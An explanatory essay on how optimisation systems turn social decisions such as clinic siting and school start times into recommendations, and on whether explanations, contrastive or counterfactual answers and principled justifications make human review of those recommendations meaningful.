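# Explaining the recommendations of optimisation systems, and whether explanations make human oversight of social decisions meaningful

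## How an optimisation system turns a social decision into a recommendation

An optimisation system is software that searches the permitted options for the one that scores best on a stated goal, and recommends it. Such systems help to place clinics, schedule surgery, route school buses and house refugees. Their methods come from operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning and logistics. Usually an official, the reviewer, has to accept, change or reject the recommendation before it takes effect. Developers can attach an explanation of why the system made the recommendation, in the hope that a reviewer who has read it will notice when a plan is bad. How well this works depends on psychology and institutions, but first on what went into the plan.

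### Variables, objective and constraints

To use an optimisation system, a modeller must express the decision as decision variables, an objective function and constraints. Decision variables represent the choices to be made. The objective function scores each option, and so defines what "best" means. Constraints are conditions that every permitted option must meet, such as a budget.

The United Nations' World Food Programme plans its food baskets this way. Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations for linear optimization*, describe an important part of its model as a diet problem: find the cheapest basket that still meets every nutritional requirement. In standard notation:

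minimise cᵀx, subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0

Here x lists the amount of each food, c the price of each food, and b the minimum amount of each nutrient, while A lists how much of each nutrient a unit of each food contains. This is a linear program because its formulas only add up amounts multiplied by fixed numbers. Solvers can handle very large linear programs quickly.

Some things, such as clinics, can't be sensibly divided into fractions the way a tonne of wheat can. When the variables can take only whole values, very often 1 for "fund it" and 0 for "don't", the problem becomes an integer program, which is generally much harder to solve than one that allows fractions. Thirty candidate sites already allow more than a billion combinations, so a solver has to find ways to rule out large groups of them without checking each one.

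### Four districts and a budget of ten

Suppose a health ministry has 10 units of money, and four districts each want a clinic.

| District | Cost | People reached | People per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| East | 4 | 36 | 9 |
| South | 6 | 54 | 9 |
| West | 3 | 24 | 8 |

Let N, E, S and W each equal 1 if the ministry funds that district and 0 if it does not. The integer program is then:

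maximise 50N + 36E + 54S + 24W, subject to 5N + 4E + 6S + 3W ≤ 10

Even the three cheapest clinics together cost 12, so no plan can include more than two. North and South would reach 104 people but cost 11, which is over budget. The other five pairs are affordable.

| Pair | Cost | People reached |
|---|---|---|
| East and South | 10 | 90 |
| North and East | 9 | 86 |
| South and West | 9 | 78 |
| North and West | 8 | 74 |
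| East and West | 7 | 60 |

Funding East and South reaches the most people, 90, and leaves North with nothing, even though North reaches the most people per unit of cost. A planner working down the value-for-money column would fund North, find that South no longer fits the budget, add East, and reach 86 people with one unit unspent. East and South are each slightly worse value than North, but together they use the whole budget. An official in North might reasonably suspect a mistake, but the result is correct.

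### What "optimal" claims

A plan is optimal if it scores at least as well as every other permitted option, but this comparison uses only the model's objective and data.

Kurtz and colleagues note that a linear program can have more than one optimal solution, and that which one the software returns may depend on the algorithm. If North had reached 54 people, North and East would have tied with East and South at 90. North and East would have left one unit of money unspent, but the objective function puts no value on unspent money, so the software's internal workings would have determined which plan it recommended.

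A recommendation is optimal only with respect to the factors the modeller included. *Perspectives on MS Applications*, an older comment from a practitioner, reserves "true optimization" for work that considers every factor with a significant bearing on the situation. A formula whose only term is the number of people reached would be very unlikely to meet that standard.

In practice, optimisation systems often cannot guarantee even a mathematically optimal recommendation. Ethiopia's Ministry of Health faces the clinic problem on a much larger scale. It plans more than 2,000 upgraded health posts, at 300,000 to 400,000 dollars each before staff and equipment, and can pay for only some of them each year. Choo, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) built a planning tool with the ministry, described in *Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia*. The planning problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method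 always finds the exact optimum in reasonable time. The tool therefore chooses sites greedily, at each step adding the one that covers the most additional people. For the simplest version of the problem, this method is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage. When districts have quotas, the guarantee drops to a half.

Those are worst-case minimums, and a real plan may come much closer to the optimum. On a small practice grid, the greedy method covered 62 people and a hypothetical expert plan covered 60. A method that started from part of the expert's plan found the true optimum, 67. A reviewer who hears that software has "optimised" a plan would probably not guess that another plan may score better on the model's own measure.

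### Predictions go in, a plan comes out

The figure of 54 people for South is a prediction, while "Fund South" is a recommended action. The usual way to produce a recommendation is to predict the unknown numbers and then feed them to the optimiser as if they were facts. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty (2026)* describes this routine, known as predict-then-optimise, as still dominant in many applications. In the Ethiopian tool, the inputs include population forecasts for each square kilometre for 2026 to 2030 and estimates of walking time between the squares.

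How much a wrong prediction matters depends on where it falls. Suppose the forecast for West is 10 people when the truth is 24. The error is large, but East and South still win and nobody is worse off. Now suppose instead that the forecast for South is 49 when the truth is 54. The error is about a third of the size, yet East and South now score 85 on paper, North and East win with 86, and the ministry gives up 4 people it could have reached. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed judging predictions by this second kind of damage:

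decision loss = true value of the best plan − true value of the plan chosen from the forecasts

The first forecast has a decision loss of 0 and the second a loss of 4, although the second is more accurate by any ordinary measure.

Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives an example in which a better statistical fit leads to worse decisions. A traveller chooses between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and a road whose cost varies with conditions, summarised by a number x. The fixed-cost road is the right choice when x is below about 1, and the variable-cost road is right above that. A line that fits the cost data closely puts the switch at 4, so it picks the wrong road when x is between 1 and 4. Another line fits much worse overall but happens to put the switch in the right place. Accuracy far from the switching point improves the fit without changing which road is chosen.

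Errors in the constraints cause a different problem. *Decision-Aware Predictions for Right-Hand Side Parameters in Linear Programs (2026)* points out that they can leave the optimiser with no permitted option. In the clinic example, they could make the recommended plan unaffordable. If South turns out to cost 7, the plan costs 11, which is more than the ministry can pay. Forecast errors can make a plan fail, but these examples don't show that they usually do. Choo and colleagues found that uncertainty in population forecasts did not substantially affect coverage.

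Even an accurate prediction may measure the wrong thing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of deciding who gets help. One ranks people by how badly they would fare without it, E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome with no intervention for a person with characteristics X. The other ranks them by how much the help would change their outcome, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]. The two rankings can differ because the people in the worst position are not always those whom a given programme helps most. Putting the neediest first fits common ideas of fairness, and Liu, Raji and colleagues do not say that either ranking is always right. They ask only that institutions make the choice openly. They also describe health systems that use predictions of a patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need, largely because billing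 records are the data they have. Their cases are mostly predictive scores about individuals, not optimised plans, but the same mistake is easy to make with clinics, where "people reached" may count those who live nearby, which is a poor measure of how many will be healthier.

### What people decide before the search begins

Somebody had to decide what "reached" means. In the Ethiopian model, a person counts as reached if they can walk to a suitable facility within two hours, so someone who lives two hours and ten minutes away adds nothing to the score, just like someone who lives a day away.

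Somebody also had to decide how much each person counts. The clinic formula gives everyone a weight of one, which is itself a choice. If the ministry counted residents of West double, say because they live furthest from a hospital, South and West would have the highest score, with 102 points, and East would lose its clinic, even though the costs, populations and budget were unchanged.

Ethiopian planners can make this sort of choice by setting target shares for each district. Choo and colleagues simulated plans for three regions, Afar, Benishangul Gumuz and Somali, with targets that favoured districts where many women give birth at home unassisted, or where few receive postnatal care. They compared these with plans that only maximised coverage, which consistently left at least one district with none of its target share. Enforcing the targets reduced coverage fairly little, and the reduction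 shrank as budgets grew. Choo and colleagues present the results as a proof of concept, not as official recommendations, so they don't show what the ministry would accept. The results do suggest that a planner who ignores distribution may gain very little coverage by doing so.

The optimiser treats the budget of 10 as fixed because someone entered it as a constraint, and it ranks only the plans that fit within it. Liu and colleagues remark that agencies often use predictions to ration a scarce resource when more of the resource might serve their goals better. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off (2025)* models this trade-off formally, comparing better prediction with a greater capacity to screen people, and finds that prediction is not always the most important factor. Both works concern predictive targeting, but the point applies, if anything, more strongly to an optimised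 plan, because a limit that a minister could raise enters the program in the same form as one that nobody can change.

Some considerations that matter to a social decision never get into the optimisation program. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert judgement and negotiation between stakeholders still dominate the final allocation of health posts. Experts know about terrain and local politics, but they express this knowledge in sentences, which are hard to turn into an objective function. The paper's method uses a language model to turn written advice into an allocation by district, while guaranteeing a minimum level of coverage. Planners set two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β, and the plan keeps at least 1 − e^(−αβ) of the best possible coverage. This minimum is about 63 per cent when both numbers are 1 and about 22 per cent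 when both are 0.5. Planners therefore have to decide how much guaranteed coverage to give up in order to follow the advice.

### Who asks what

The people involved with a recommendation want to know different things about it. *Explainable Optimization* (Aydın, Birbil and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into four roles.

The model owner, meaning the organisation or designer behind the system, asks whether the model matches the real rules. For the clinics, they might ask whether the cost of 6 for South includes staff. The operator, such as a dispatcher or a nurse in charge of a schedule, works with the plan from day to day and asks whether it will still work if conditions change. One of the paper's examples is whether a delivery route fails if traffic rises by 15 per cent. East and South use the entire budget, so any overrun would make that plan unaffordable, while North and East leave one unit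 unspent. An affected party, such as a patient, a driver or a resident of North, asks "why me?" and "what would change it?". The oversight body, a regulator or an auditor, asks whether the plan discriminates against protected groups and whether anyone can prove that the system enforced its fairness constraints.

Publishing the model would not satisfy all four, though it does help the model owner and the auditor, who can see from the clinic formula that every person counts once and that there is no fairness constraint. In *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization*, Goerigk, Hartisch and colleagues (2024) grant that linear programming is transparent in a sense, since anyone can apply the standard solution procedure, the simplex algorithm, and get the answer, though doing so takes training. They argue that people care more about why a system recommends an action than about how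 it found the solution, and cite studies from 1995 and 2000 in support. Kurtz and colleagues reach a similar view by considering local governments that want to know why the best plan opens no health centre in their district. They say the model and the solver's steps are too difficult to explain to a non-expert.

Operations researchers traditionally interpret results using the shadow price, which is the improvement in the best score from loosening a constraint by one unit. The clinic example shows how little this may tell an outsider. Calculating a shadow price for the budget requires pretending that the ministry can build fractions of clinics, and the result is 9 people per extra unit of money. In reality, an eleventh unit would pay for North and South, which reach 104 people, a gain of 14, but East would lose its clinic. An official in East would learn neither fact from the shadow price.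 Tools of this kind were never meant for people affected by a decision, such as a nurse who questions her shift. Aydın and colleagues complain that they are technical, hold only near the current solution, and serve to check the model.

Their paper calls for a field of "explainable optimisation", in which modellers would treat explanation as a design criterion alongside feasibility and solution time. Modellers might accept a slightly worse plan because people can understand it, and they would test whether users catch flawed recommendations. The authors argue from illustrative cases and earlier literature, and run no experiment. To support their warning that unexplained plans drive staff away, they cite, among other support, a study of truck drivers in which transparency was associated with a sense of fairness, which was in turn associated with intentions to quit. This evidence is fairly indirect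 and doesn't establish causation. The authors seem right that formulas don't answer most people's questions, but the benefits of answering those questions need separate evidence.

Answering some of the questions also takes more than an explanation. A resident of West who asks why her neighbours count no more than people in North wants a justification, an account of why the decision is good or rightful. A description of the search cannot provide that.

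Meaningful oversight, which some laws now require in some form, is review by someone who has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome, and who changes it when it is wrong. Suppose the ministry official who signs off on the recommendation knows that floods cut the road to South for three months a year. To use that knowledge, she needs to find out that the figure of 54 assumes a dry road. She also needs an afternoon to ask about it and the power to fund North and East instead, even though the calculated total for that pair is 4 people lower. If the form shows only "East and South, 90 people, optimal", she has no reason to connect the floods with the total.

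## Explaining a recommendation and justifying it

The official whose form reads "East and South, 90 people, optimal" may ask why. The answer could be an explanation of how the software arrived at that pair, or a justification, which gives her a reason to sign.

The question "why?" can ask for either an explanation or a justification. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The answer to why planets are spherical is the physics that formed them, whereas the answer to why ball bearings are spherical includes the purpose their designer had in making them round. A recommended plan is more like a ball bearing, since people built the model for a purpose. Knowing that purpose still doesn't justify the plan, because the purpose may be bad.

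### Where different authors draw the line

Miller takes his definition of justification from Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton's 2017 survey of the field. In their usage, a justification explains why a decision is good, but does not necessarily aim to describe how the system made it. The ministry could therefore justify funding East and South by pointing to high child mortality in both districts, even though the program contains no figures on it.

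Lawyers ask for a justification as well as an explanation. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) treats an explanation as an account of the main factors that led to a decision. A justification consists of that explanation and the reasons why the decision is right and just. By that standard, the argument from child mortality is incomplete, because the ministry would also have to disclose that the software chose the pair by counting people, and defend that method.

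A third usage of "justify" concerns whether an output is true more than whether it is good. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) credits Or Biran and Kathleen McKeown with separating the question of how a system arrived at a prediction from the question of why anyone should believe it is correct. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017), Biran and McKeown used knowledge of the subject matter to generate written justifications for people without technical training. These helped people in their experiment decide whether predictions were accurate. The study concerned predictions, not optimised plans. In this sense, one can justify a forecast of 54 people for South without any view on whether South should get a clinic.

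Many authors don't distinguish explanation from justification. *Asking Why in AI*, which looks at modern explainability from the perspective of older AI research, reports the common definition of an explanation as "a reason or justification" for an action or belief. In *The human-AI relationship in decision-making*, Ferreira and Monteiro (2021) found writers who use the terms as synonyms, writers who make justification a type of explanation, and writers who keep them apart. Ferreira and Monteiro place Biran and McKeown in the first group, which is hard to reconcile with Mittelstadt and colleagues' reading of Biran and McKeown.

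CheXplain, one of the systems that Ferreira and Monteiro discuss, helps doctors who are not radiologists to read chest X-rays. Its designers distinguish explanations, which describe how the software processed the pixels, from justifications, which give outside information such as the patient's history or how common a diagnosis is. The doctors often wanted the outside information.

### Rule traces and missing reasons

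Engineers met this problem decades ago in expert systems, programs that reach conclusions by applying if-then rules collected from specialists. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, describes explanation in the 1970s and 1980s as largely a matter of putting a program's internal goals and strategy into words. The best-known example is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on bacterial infections. A doctor could ask why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would print the rules whose conditions the patient's data met.

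One rule in this style excluded tetracycline for children under eight. William Clancey's 1983 article, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, uses it to illustrate what such a trace leaves out. Tetracycline binds to growing teeth and bones and stains the teeth. The specialist behind the rule knew this, but the reason was left out because the program could give the right advice without it. A doctor who read the trace learned that the child's age had ruled out the drug but not why age mattered, so she had no way to recognise an exception, such as an infection dangerous enough to justify staining the child's teeth.

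William Swartout's XPLAIN, also from 1983, was an attempt to fill the gap. It generated an advice program from medical facts and principles, and recorded which principle had led to each part of the program. A user who questioned a step could then see the medical reasoning behind it.

Most optimisation systems are closer to MYCIN. They can report that the budget ruled out funding both North and South, but the reasons for setting the budget at 10, or for counting a two-hour walk as "reached", are usually in somebody's head or in the minutes of a meeting.

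The computer scientist Ed Felten calls the wider problem injustice. As Mueller and colleagues summarise his list, injustice covers cases where people understand how the algorithm works but want to know how its workings fit a legal or moral code. The list also has three other categories: some algorithms are secret, some are too complex for a layperson to follow, and some use defensible information to reach unreasonable decisions.

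### Three questions about one plan

For an optimised plan, it helps to split "why?" into three questions, because different evidence settles each of them.

| Question | In the clinic example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What produced the output? | Which figures, weights and constraints led to East and South | The model and the data it ran on |
| Is the output correct under the model? | Whether any affordable plan scores more than 90 | Arithmetic |
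| Is the model's goal the right one? | Whether to maximise the number of people reached, counting each person once | Argument about what the ministry owes to whom |

The arithmetic for four districts is easy to check, but the recommendation is justified only if the figures are also correct. Checking the arithmetic doesn't show that a clinic in South would reach 54 people.

A small change to the weights separates the question about the goal from the other two. Let each resident of North count as w people, and let everyone else still count as one. Then:

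score of North and East = 50w + 36

score of East and South = 36 + 54 = 90

North and East win when 50w + 36 > 90, that is, when w > 1.08

East is in both plans, so its 36 people cancel out and the choice depends on whether 50w is more than 54. With a weight of 1, the software recommends East and South, by 90 points to 86. With a weight of 1.1, it recommends North and East, by 91 to 90.

Each result has a complete explanation. East and South have the highest score of any affordable plan when the weights are equal, and North and East do when North has a weight of 1.1. Anyone can verify that both statements are true, but neither helps them decide whether a resident of North should count for 1 or 1.1.

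The calculation does help the official see which disagreements matter. If she varies the weight on East instead, the recommendation stays the same for any value above two thirds, so she can ignore most arguments about how much people in East should count. But the argument about whether North deserves an extra 8 per cent matters, because it determines where a clinic goes.

You can't tell from the number alone how it should be justified. Suppose the census missed some households in North and the modeller multiplies 50 by 1.1 to correct for it. The program would do the same calculation if the ministry had chosen the 1.1 to favour North. But the modeller has to defend the correction with evidence about the census, while the ministry has to argue why people in North should come first, perhaps because they are poorer or have waited longer.

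### True explanations of bad decisions, and good reasons that changed nothing

Suppose the ministry set North's weight at 1.1 because the minister's parliamentary seat is there. The software could attach this explanation: "The model counts each resident of North as 1.1 people. On that basis North and East score 91, and the next best plan scores 90." This is a faithful account of how the model chose the plan, but the decision is still an abuse of office. Plainer language would not improve the decision, although it would make it easier for people in South to object.

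Credit scoring is a less contrived example. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives sample explanations for rejected loan applications. One is that the applicant's age of 55 accounted for 40 per cent of the rejection, and another is that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had been 50 or younger. If these explanations are accurate, they are good ones, but they may also be evidence of age discrimination.

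The opposite failure is to give a good reason that had no influence on the result. Suppose the ministry announces that it chose North and East because the plan costs only 9 and leaves a unit in reserve for overruns. The plan does leave that reserve, and many people would find the reason sensible. But the reserve played no part in the choice. If North's clinic cost 6 instead of 5, there would be no reserve, and with the weight of 1.1 the software would still recommend North and East, by 91 to 90.

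This matters even if the reason is a good one. It may matter less for a single decision, since North and East might be the wiser plan. But the official will probably use the same model next year, and nothing in it will protect a reserve. Residents of South who hear only about the reserve will also argue about the reserve instead of the weight, which is what they have grounds to contest.

People who supply explanations can have an interest in this kind of substitution. Miller observes that if the aim is to win someone's trust, persuading them that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than telling them its true cause. Mittelstadt and colleagues caution that an organisation can offer a rational-looking basis for an unjustifiable decision so that the person affected does not contest it. They cite the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's warning that an explanation may attribute a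 decision to an acceptable factor, such as a postcode or "leadership", that stands in for a legally protected characteristic.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment as evidence that people comply more readily with a computer's request when it comes with something resembling a justification. The experiment studied "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but give no real information. They also cite a survey of several hundred papers, up to 2017, which found that researchers were becoming more interested in explanations that persuade, satisfy or build trust, while interest in explanations that show how a system works had levelled off or fallen. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think it plausible that the trend has since grown stronger, but they give no later count.

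### Does the law need justification in place of explanation?

Some laws give people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, and Górski asks what such an explanation should contain. His subject is credit scoring in the European Union, so the systems he discusses predict how individuals will behave and do not choose plans. He argues that developers designed the usual technical explanation methods for their own use, to find faults and improve models. Consumers need something they can act on, and a list of numerical weights doesn't give them that. In earlier studies he cites, lawyers were unsure what to make of text that highlighted the passages most relevant to an AI's classification, and tax lawyers found the output of such methods quite unlike the material they normally worked with. Górski argues that a bank that provides only such output has taken part in a "regulatory fiction".

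He replaces it with a justification, which consists of a convincing account of the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them. The idea rests on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, meaning how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. A judge may reach a verdict partly through intuition or bias, but people ask the judge for reasons based on law, not a record of which neurons fired.

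Górski also compares a bank that uses a credit score to a judge who hears an expert witness. Polish courts rarely depart from expert opinion, but they are not bound by it, and a judge can't simply write that the expert has decided the case. The comparison also fits the clinic official, who may rely heavily on the software, but for whom "the software recommended it" would be a poor reason to record.

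Górski's conclusion is less radical than his paper's title. He wants courts to read the right to explanation broadly enough to include a legal justification as well as a technical explanation, so even he does not quite claim that one should replace the other.

There is also reason to be wary of the comparison with judges. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues describe four purposes of giving reasons in law: making decisions better and more just, enabling people to challenge them, respecting the people on both sides as capable of reasoning, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. Much of this works through the effect on a human decision-maker. A judge who knows she must write down her reasons tends to work more slowly and carefully. She worries about appeals and her colleagues' opinions, and what she writes constrains her in later cases. These pressures don't affect software. Wasserman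 Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations addressed to the people affected by automated decisions fail at the first three purposes or don't suit them, and do well only at strengthening authority. They find this alarming, since an explanation can make a wrong decision easier to accept.

Their argument is a legal analysis, not an experiment, and it assumes that a machine has replaced the human decision-maker. If an official must still approve a plan, having to write her own reasons might well make her examine it more carefully. A justification that someone else, or another program, writes afterwards is unlikely to have this effect. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules because such models sometimes invent facts. He acknowledges that the drafts might only seem convincing. Unless something ties them to what determined the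 output, they could be much like the announcement about the reserve.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, make the best case against dropping explanation altogether. They call explanations of technical systems "necessary but not sufficient" for the aims of law and policy. Those aims mostly concern whether the basis of a decision is acceptable, for instance under rules against discrimination, and people can't assess that basis until they know what it is. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, likewise sees most research on explainable AI as meant to help people assess whether an automated decision is justified. In the clinic example, nobody can attack or defend the weight of 1.1 until they know that the model contains it. Górski's own illustration supports this too, since the applicant can argue age discrimination only because a technical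 explanation revealed that her age counted against her.

Explanation is therefore still needed, but this doesn't settle who should receive it. Górski is surely right that a table of weights is no use to most loan applicants. But an auditor, a journalist or an applicant's lawyer may be able to use it for the applicant, and then put what they find in terms the applicant can argue with.

Finding the premises doesn't settle whether they are acceptable. Selbst and Barocas think that people usually rely on intuition here without noticing, reading a description of the model and asking whether it seems reasonable. This works for obviously good and obviously bad rules, but machine learning is valuable partly because it finds real patterns that nobody would have guessed, and intuition is little help in judging a rule that is merely strange. Optimisation models are somewhat easier to judge because people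 usually write the objective function themselves, so they can understand a weight of 1.1 for North even if its consequences surprise them.

When intuition is not enough to judge a model, Selbst and Barocas recommend documenting how it was developed, including the options considered and rejected. Suppose the clinic modeller tried a weight of 1.02 for North, then 1.05, then 1.1, and stopped when North won. A perfect explanation of the finished model would include the 1.1 but not the earlier attempts, which only a record of the process would reveal.

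### Justifications computed from agreed principles

If people can agree on principles in advance, a computer can sometimes work out a justification from those principles. Voting theory has some of the clearest results. Suppose a health board has money for one more clinic, and its three members rank three districts.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | North | East | South |
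| Bruno | South | East | North |
| Chen | East | South | North |

Each district has one first place, so counting first choices produces a tie. Now suppose the board has accepted three principles, which voting theorists call axioms:

- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, her first choice wins.
- Cancellation: if, for every pair of options, equal numbers of voters prefer each one to the other, all the options tie.
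- Reinforcement: if two groups vote separately and some options win in both votes, exactly those options win when the groups vote together.

Amina and Bruno have opposite rankings, so all three districts tie in a vote between the two of them, by cancellation. East wins when Chen votes alone, by faithfulness. East is the only district that wins in both groups, so it wins overall, by reinforcement. Every voting rule that satisfies the three principles must therefore choose East, and a supporter of South who accepts the ballots has to say which principle she rejects.

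Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, turned this style of argument into a computational problem. Their justification has two parts: a set of principles, and an explanation made up of particular applications of those principles, like the three steps above. Together the steps must force the outcome, and removing any one must break the argument. The principles must come from a list that the user supplies, and at least one voting rule must obey all the principles in the set. The software treats the result of every possible election as an unknown and each application of a principle as a constraint. It then looks for a minimal set of constraints that rules out every outcome except the one being justified. The number of possible elections grows very fast, from 216 with three voters and three options to nearly 8 million with five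 voters and four options.

The requirement that some rule obeys all the principles prevents a justification from resting on contradictory premises. Suppose three voters rank North first, East second and South third, while two rank East first, South second and North third. The majority principle, that an option with more than half the first places must win, justifies North. The Borda rule, which here gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, elects East by 7 points to North's 6. H. Peyton Young proved in 1974 that the Borda rule is the only one that satisfies faithfulness, cancellation and reinforcement while treating all the options alike. Those principles therefore justify East as rigorously as the majority principle justifies North. If a board adopted them together with the majority principle, its premises would contradict each other, and it could derive from them that any district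 should win.

A proof that is too long to read is of little use to a board. *Explainable Voting* (Peters, Procaccia, Psomas and Zhou, 2020) shows that an argument from principles can justify any Borda outcome in a number of steps at most proportional to the square of the number of options, however many voters there are. It also proves that some elections need that many steps, up to a constant factor, whichever argument of this kind is used. Doubling the number of options therefore makes the worst case roughly four times as long. A board could comfortably follow an argument about three options, but with twenty, few board members would follow every step.

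Unusually, these arguments can justify a result without describing how the software found it. A program that adds up Borda points makes no use of cancellation or reinforcement. This is harmless because the proof shows that the principles require the outcome, whatever the program did. No such proof supported the ministry's remark about its reserve. The hard part is getting people to agree on the principles and to keep agreeing once they see the results.

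### Boston's school start times

In Boston in 2017, a plan to change school start times collapsed within weeks, even though officials had stated goals, an optimised timetable and a unanimous vote. The MIT researchers Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin developed the method behind the timetable and describe it in *Optimizing Schools' Start Time and Bus Routes* (2019). Many school districts stagger their start times so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning. This saves money but makes some schools start early, and the researchers cite medical evidence that early starts harm teenagers. Their model assigns every school a start time, balancing transport costs against other goals. It uses local search, which improves a timetable through successive small changes and finds good solutions without proving that they are the best.

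In December 2017 the Boston School Committee approved the city's first reform of school start times in 30 years. The district then published each school's new start time. High schools would generally start later, but many elementary schools would start earlier, some at 7:15 a.m. Parents protested that young children would finish early in the afternoon, when many parents were still at work, and that the district had not properly consulted them. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, announced that the new times would not take effect the following autumn.

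Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts defended the software in the *Boston Globe*, under a headline to the effect that the algorithm shouldn't be blamed for doing what school officials had asked. That seems fair. Even if a parent had received an accurate explanation, for example that her daughter's school had to start at 7:15 because the high schools needed the buses later, she would still have wanted to know why her family should be worse off so that teenagers could sleep better.

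The committee had voted for general aims, which are easy to support. Until parents saw the start times, it wasn't clear how much disruption to one family was acceptable for the sake of another. Some may have agreed that teenagers should start later, then changed their minds about how much disruption that justified. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, since people often find out what they think of a principle by seeing what it requires.

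The same researchers also redesigned the district's bus routes, and that part of the work went ahead. They report that Boston ran 50 fewer buses and saved $5 million a year while maintaining the quality of service. The new routes may have gone ahead partly because hardly anyone objects to providing the same service with fewer buses, and because a new bus route disrupts a family's day much less than a new start time does.

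## How a system answers "why this and not that?"

A Boston parent who asks why her daughter's school starts at 7:15 usually has another start time in mind. Similarly, an official in North wants to know why the ministry chose East and South over a plan that includes her district. Software can answer her in two ways. A contrastive explanation compares the recommended plan with the best plan that includes North. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the inputs, such as a lower clinic cost, that would have put North in the recommended plan.

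### Forcing North into the plan

*Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called CMAoE. It is designed for cases where one system decides for many people who want different things, as with a nurses' roster, so nearly every plan disappoints somebody. When a person asks why the plan lacks some feature, the software makes that feature compulsory, solves the problem again and compares the two plans.

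The new plan could differ from the original in dozens of ways, and the person who asked would have to read through all of them. CMAoE therefore penalises changes. Let N′, E′, S′ and W′ be the new funding decisions, and let n, e, s and w record whether the decision on each district has changed. The new program is:

maximise α(50N′ + 36E′ + 54S′ + 24W′) − β(n + e + s + w)

subject to 5N′ + 4E′ + 6S′ + 3W′ ≤ 10 and N′ = 1,

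n ≥ N′, e ≥ 1 − E′, s ≥ 1 − S′, w ≥ W′

The constraint N′ = 1 requires the new plan to include North. The last line counts differences from the original plan, which included East and South but not North or West. For instance, if the new plan drops South, S′ is 0 and s must be at least 1. The weights α and β determine how much a good score matters compared with staying close to the original plan.

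Only three affordable plans include North. The plan with North and East reaches 86 people and requires two changes, the plan with North and West reaches 74 with four, and North alone reaches 50 with three. The plan with North and East is therefore the best of the three, whatever the weights are.

The software then finds the differences between the two plans. A short explanation gives only the difference in score, 4 fewer people served. A full one lists every change and whom it affects: North gains a clinic for 50 people and South loses one for 54. The official learns from the full explanation that her district was competing with South rather than East, which gets a clinic under both plans.

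For other questions, the weights can matter a good deal. Suppose someone asks why the plan includes East, which already has a hospital nearby. The new constraint is E′ = 0. If the score matters most, the software compares the original with South and West, which reach 78 people, so leaving East out seems to mean reaching 12 fewer people. If having few changes matters most, it compares the original with South alone, because that takes only one change, and the loss seems to be 36 people. Both figures are correct, but the second comes from a plan that leaves 4 units of money unspent, which nobody would propose, and it makes the loss from leaving East out look three times as large.

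Zehtabi and colleagues tried both settings on 100 questions in each of four kinds of problem. In knapsack problems, which resemble the clinic problem because both involve choosing what to fit within a limit, the settings produced the same score and the same number of changes for 67 questions. In vehicle routing they did so for only 9. Explanations took less time to compute than the original plan in vehicle routing and wedding seating, and more time in knapsack problems and task allocation, but the difference was usually less than a factor of ten. An organisation with enough computing time to produce a plan can therefore usually answer questions about it as well.

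The method works only if at least one permitted plan has the requested feature. If the official asks why the ministry didn't fund both North and South, the system has no second plan to show her, because the two together cost 11. She needs to know instead which constraints conflict.

A contrastive explanation also assumes that the objective is right. Funding North is worse by 4 people only if everyone counts equally, which may be what the official disputes. Zehtabi and colleagues want to help people understand why the original plan is better than the one they expected. Their user study measured satisfaction and the desire to complain, but people can be satisfied with a bad plan.

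### Changing the inputs until North gets a clinic

A contrastive explanation compares the recommended plan with a different one, using the same data. A counterfactual explanation shows how the data would have to change for the software to recommend a different plan. For example, the local governments that Kurtz and colleagues have in mind might ask how much the budget, the building cost or the population density would have to change for them to get a health centre.

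To turn this into mathematics, the modeller has to specify which inputs may change and by how much, which plans would satisfy the person asking, and how to measure the size of a change. Because several plans can tie for best, Kurtz and colleagues define three kinds of counterfactual, which for North are:

- Weak: after the change, at least one optimal plan includes North.
- Strong: after the change, every optimal plan includes North.
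- Relative: after the change, some permitted plan includes North and scores at least a chosen fraction of the original best score, even if another plan scores higher.

Suppose only the number of people North reaches can change. At 54, North and East tie with East and South at 90, so 54 is a weak counterfactual. At 55, North and East alone have the highest score, so 55 is a strong one. For a relative counterfactual, suppose the ministry would accept 95 per cent of the original score, or 85.5. North and East already reach 86, so North could get its clinic with no change if the ministry really would accept a score up to 5 per cent lower.

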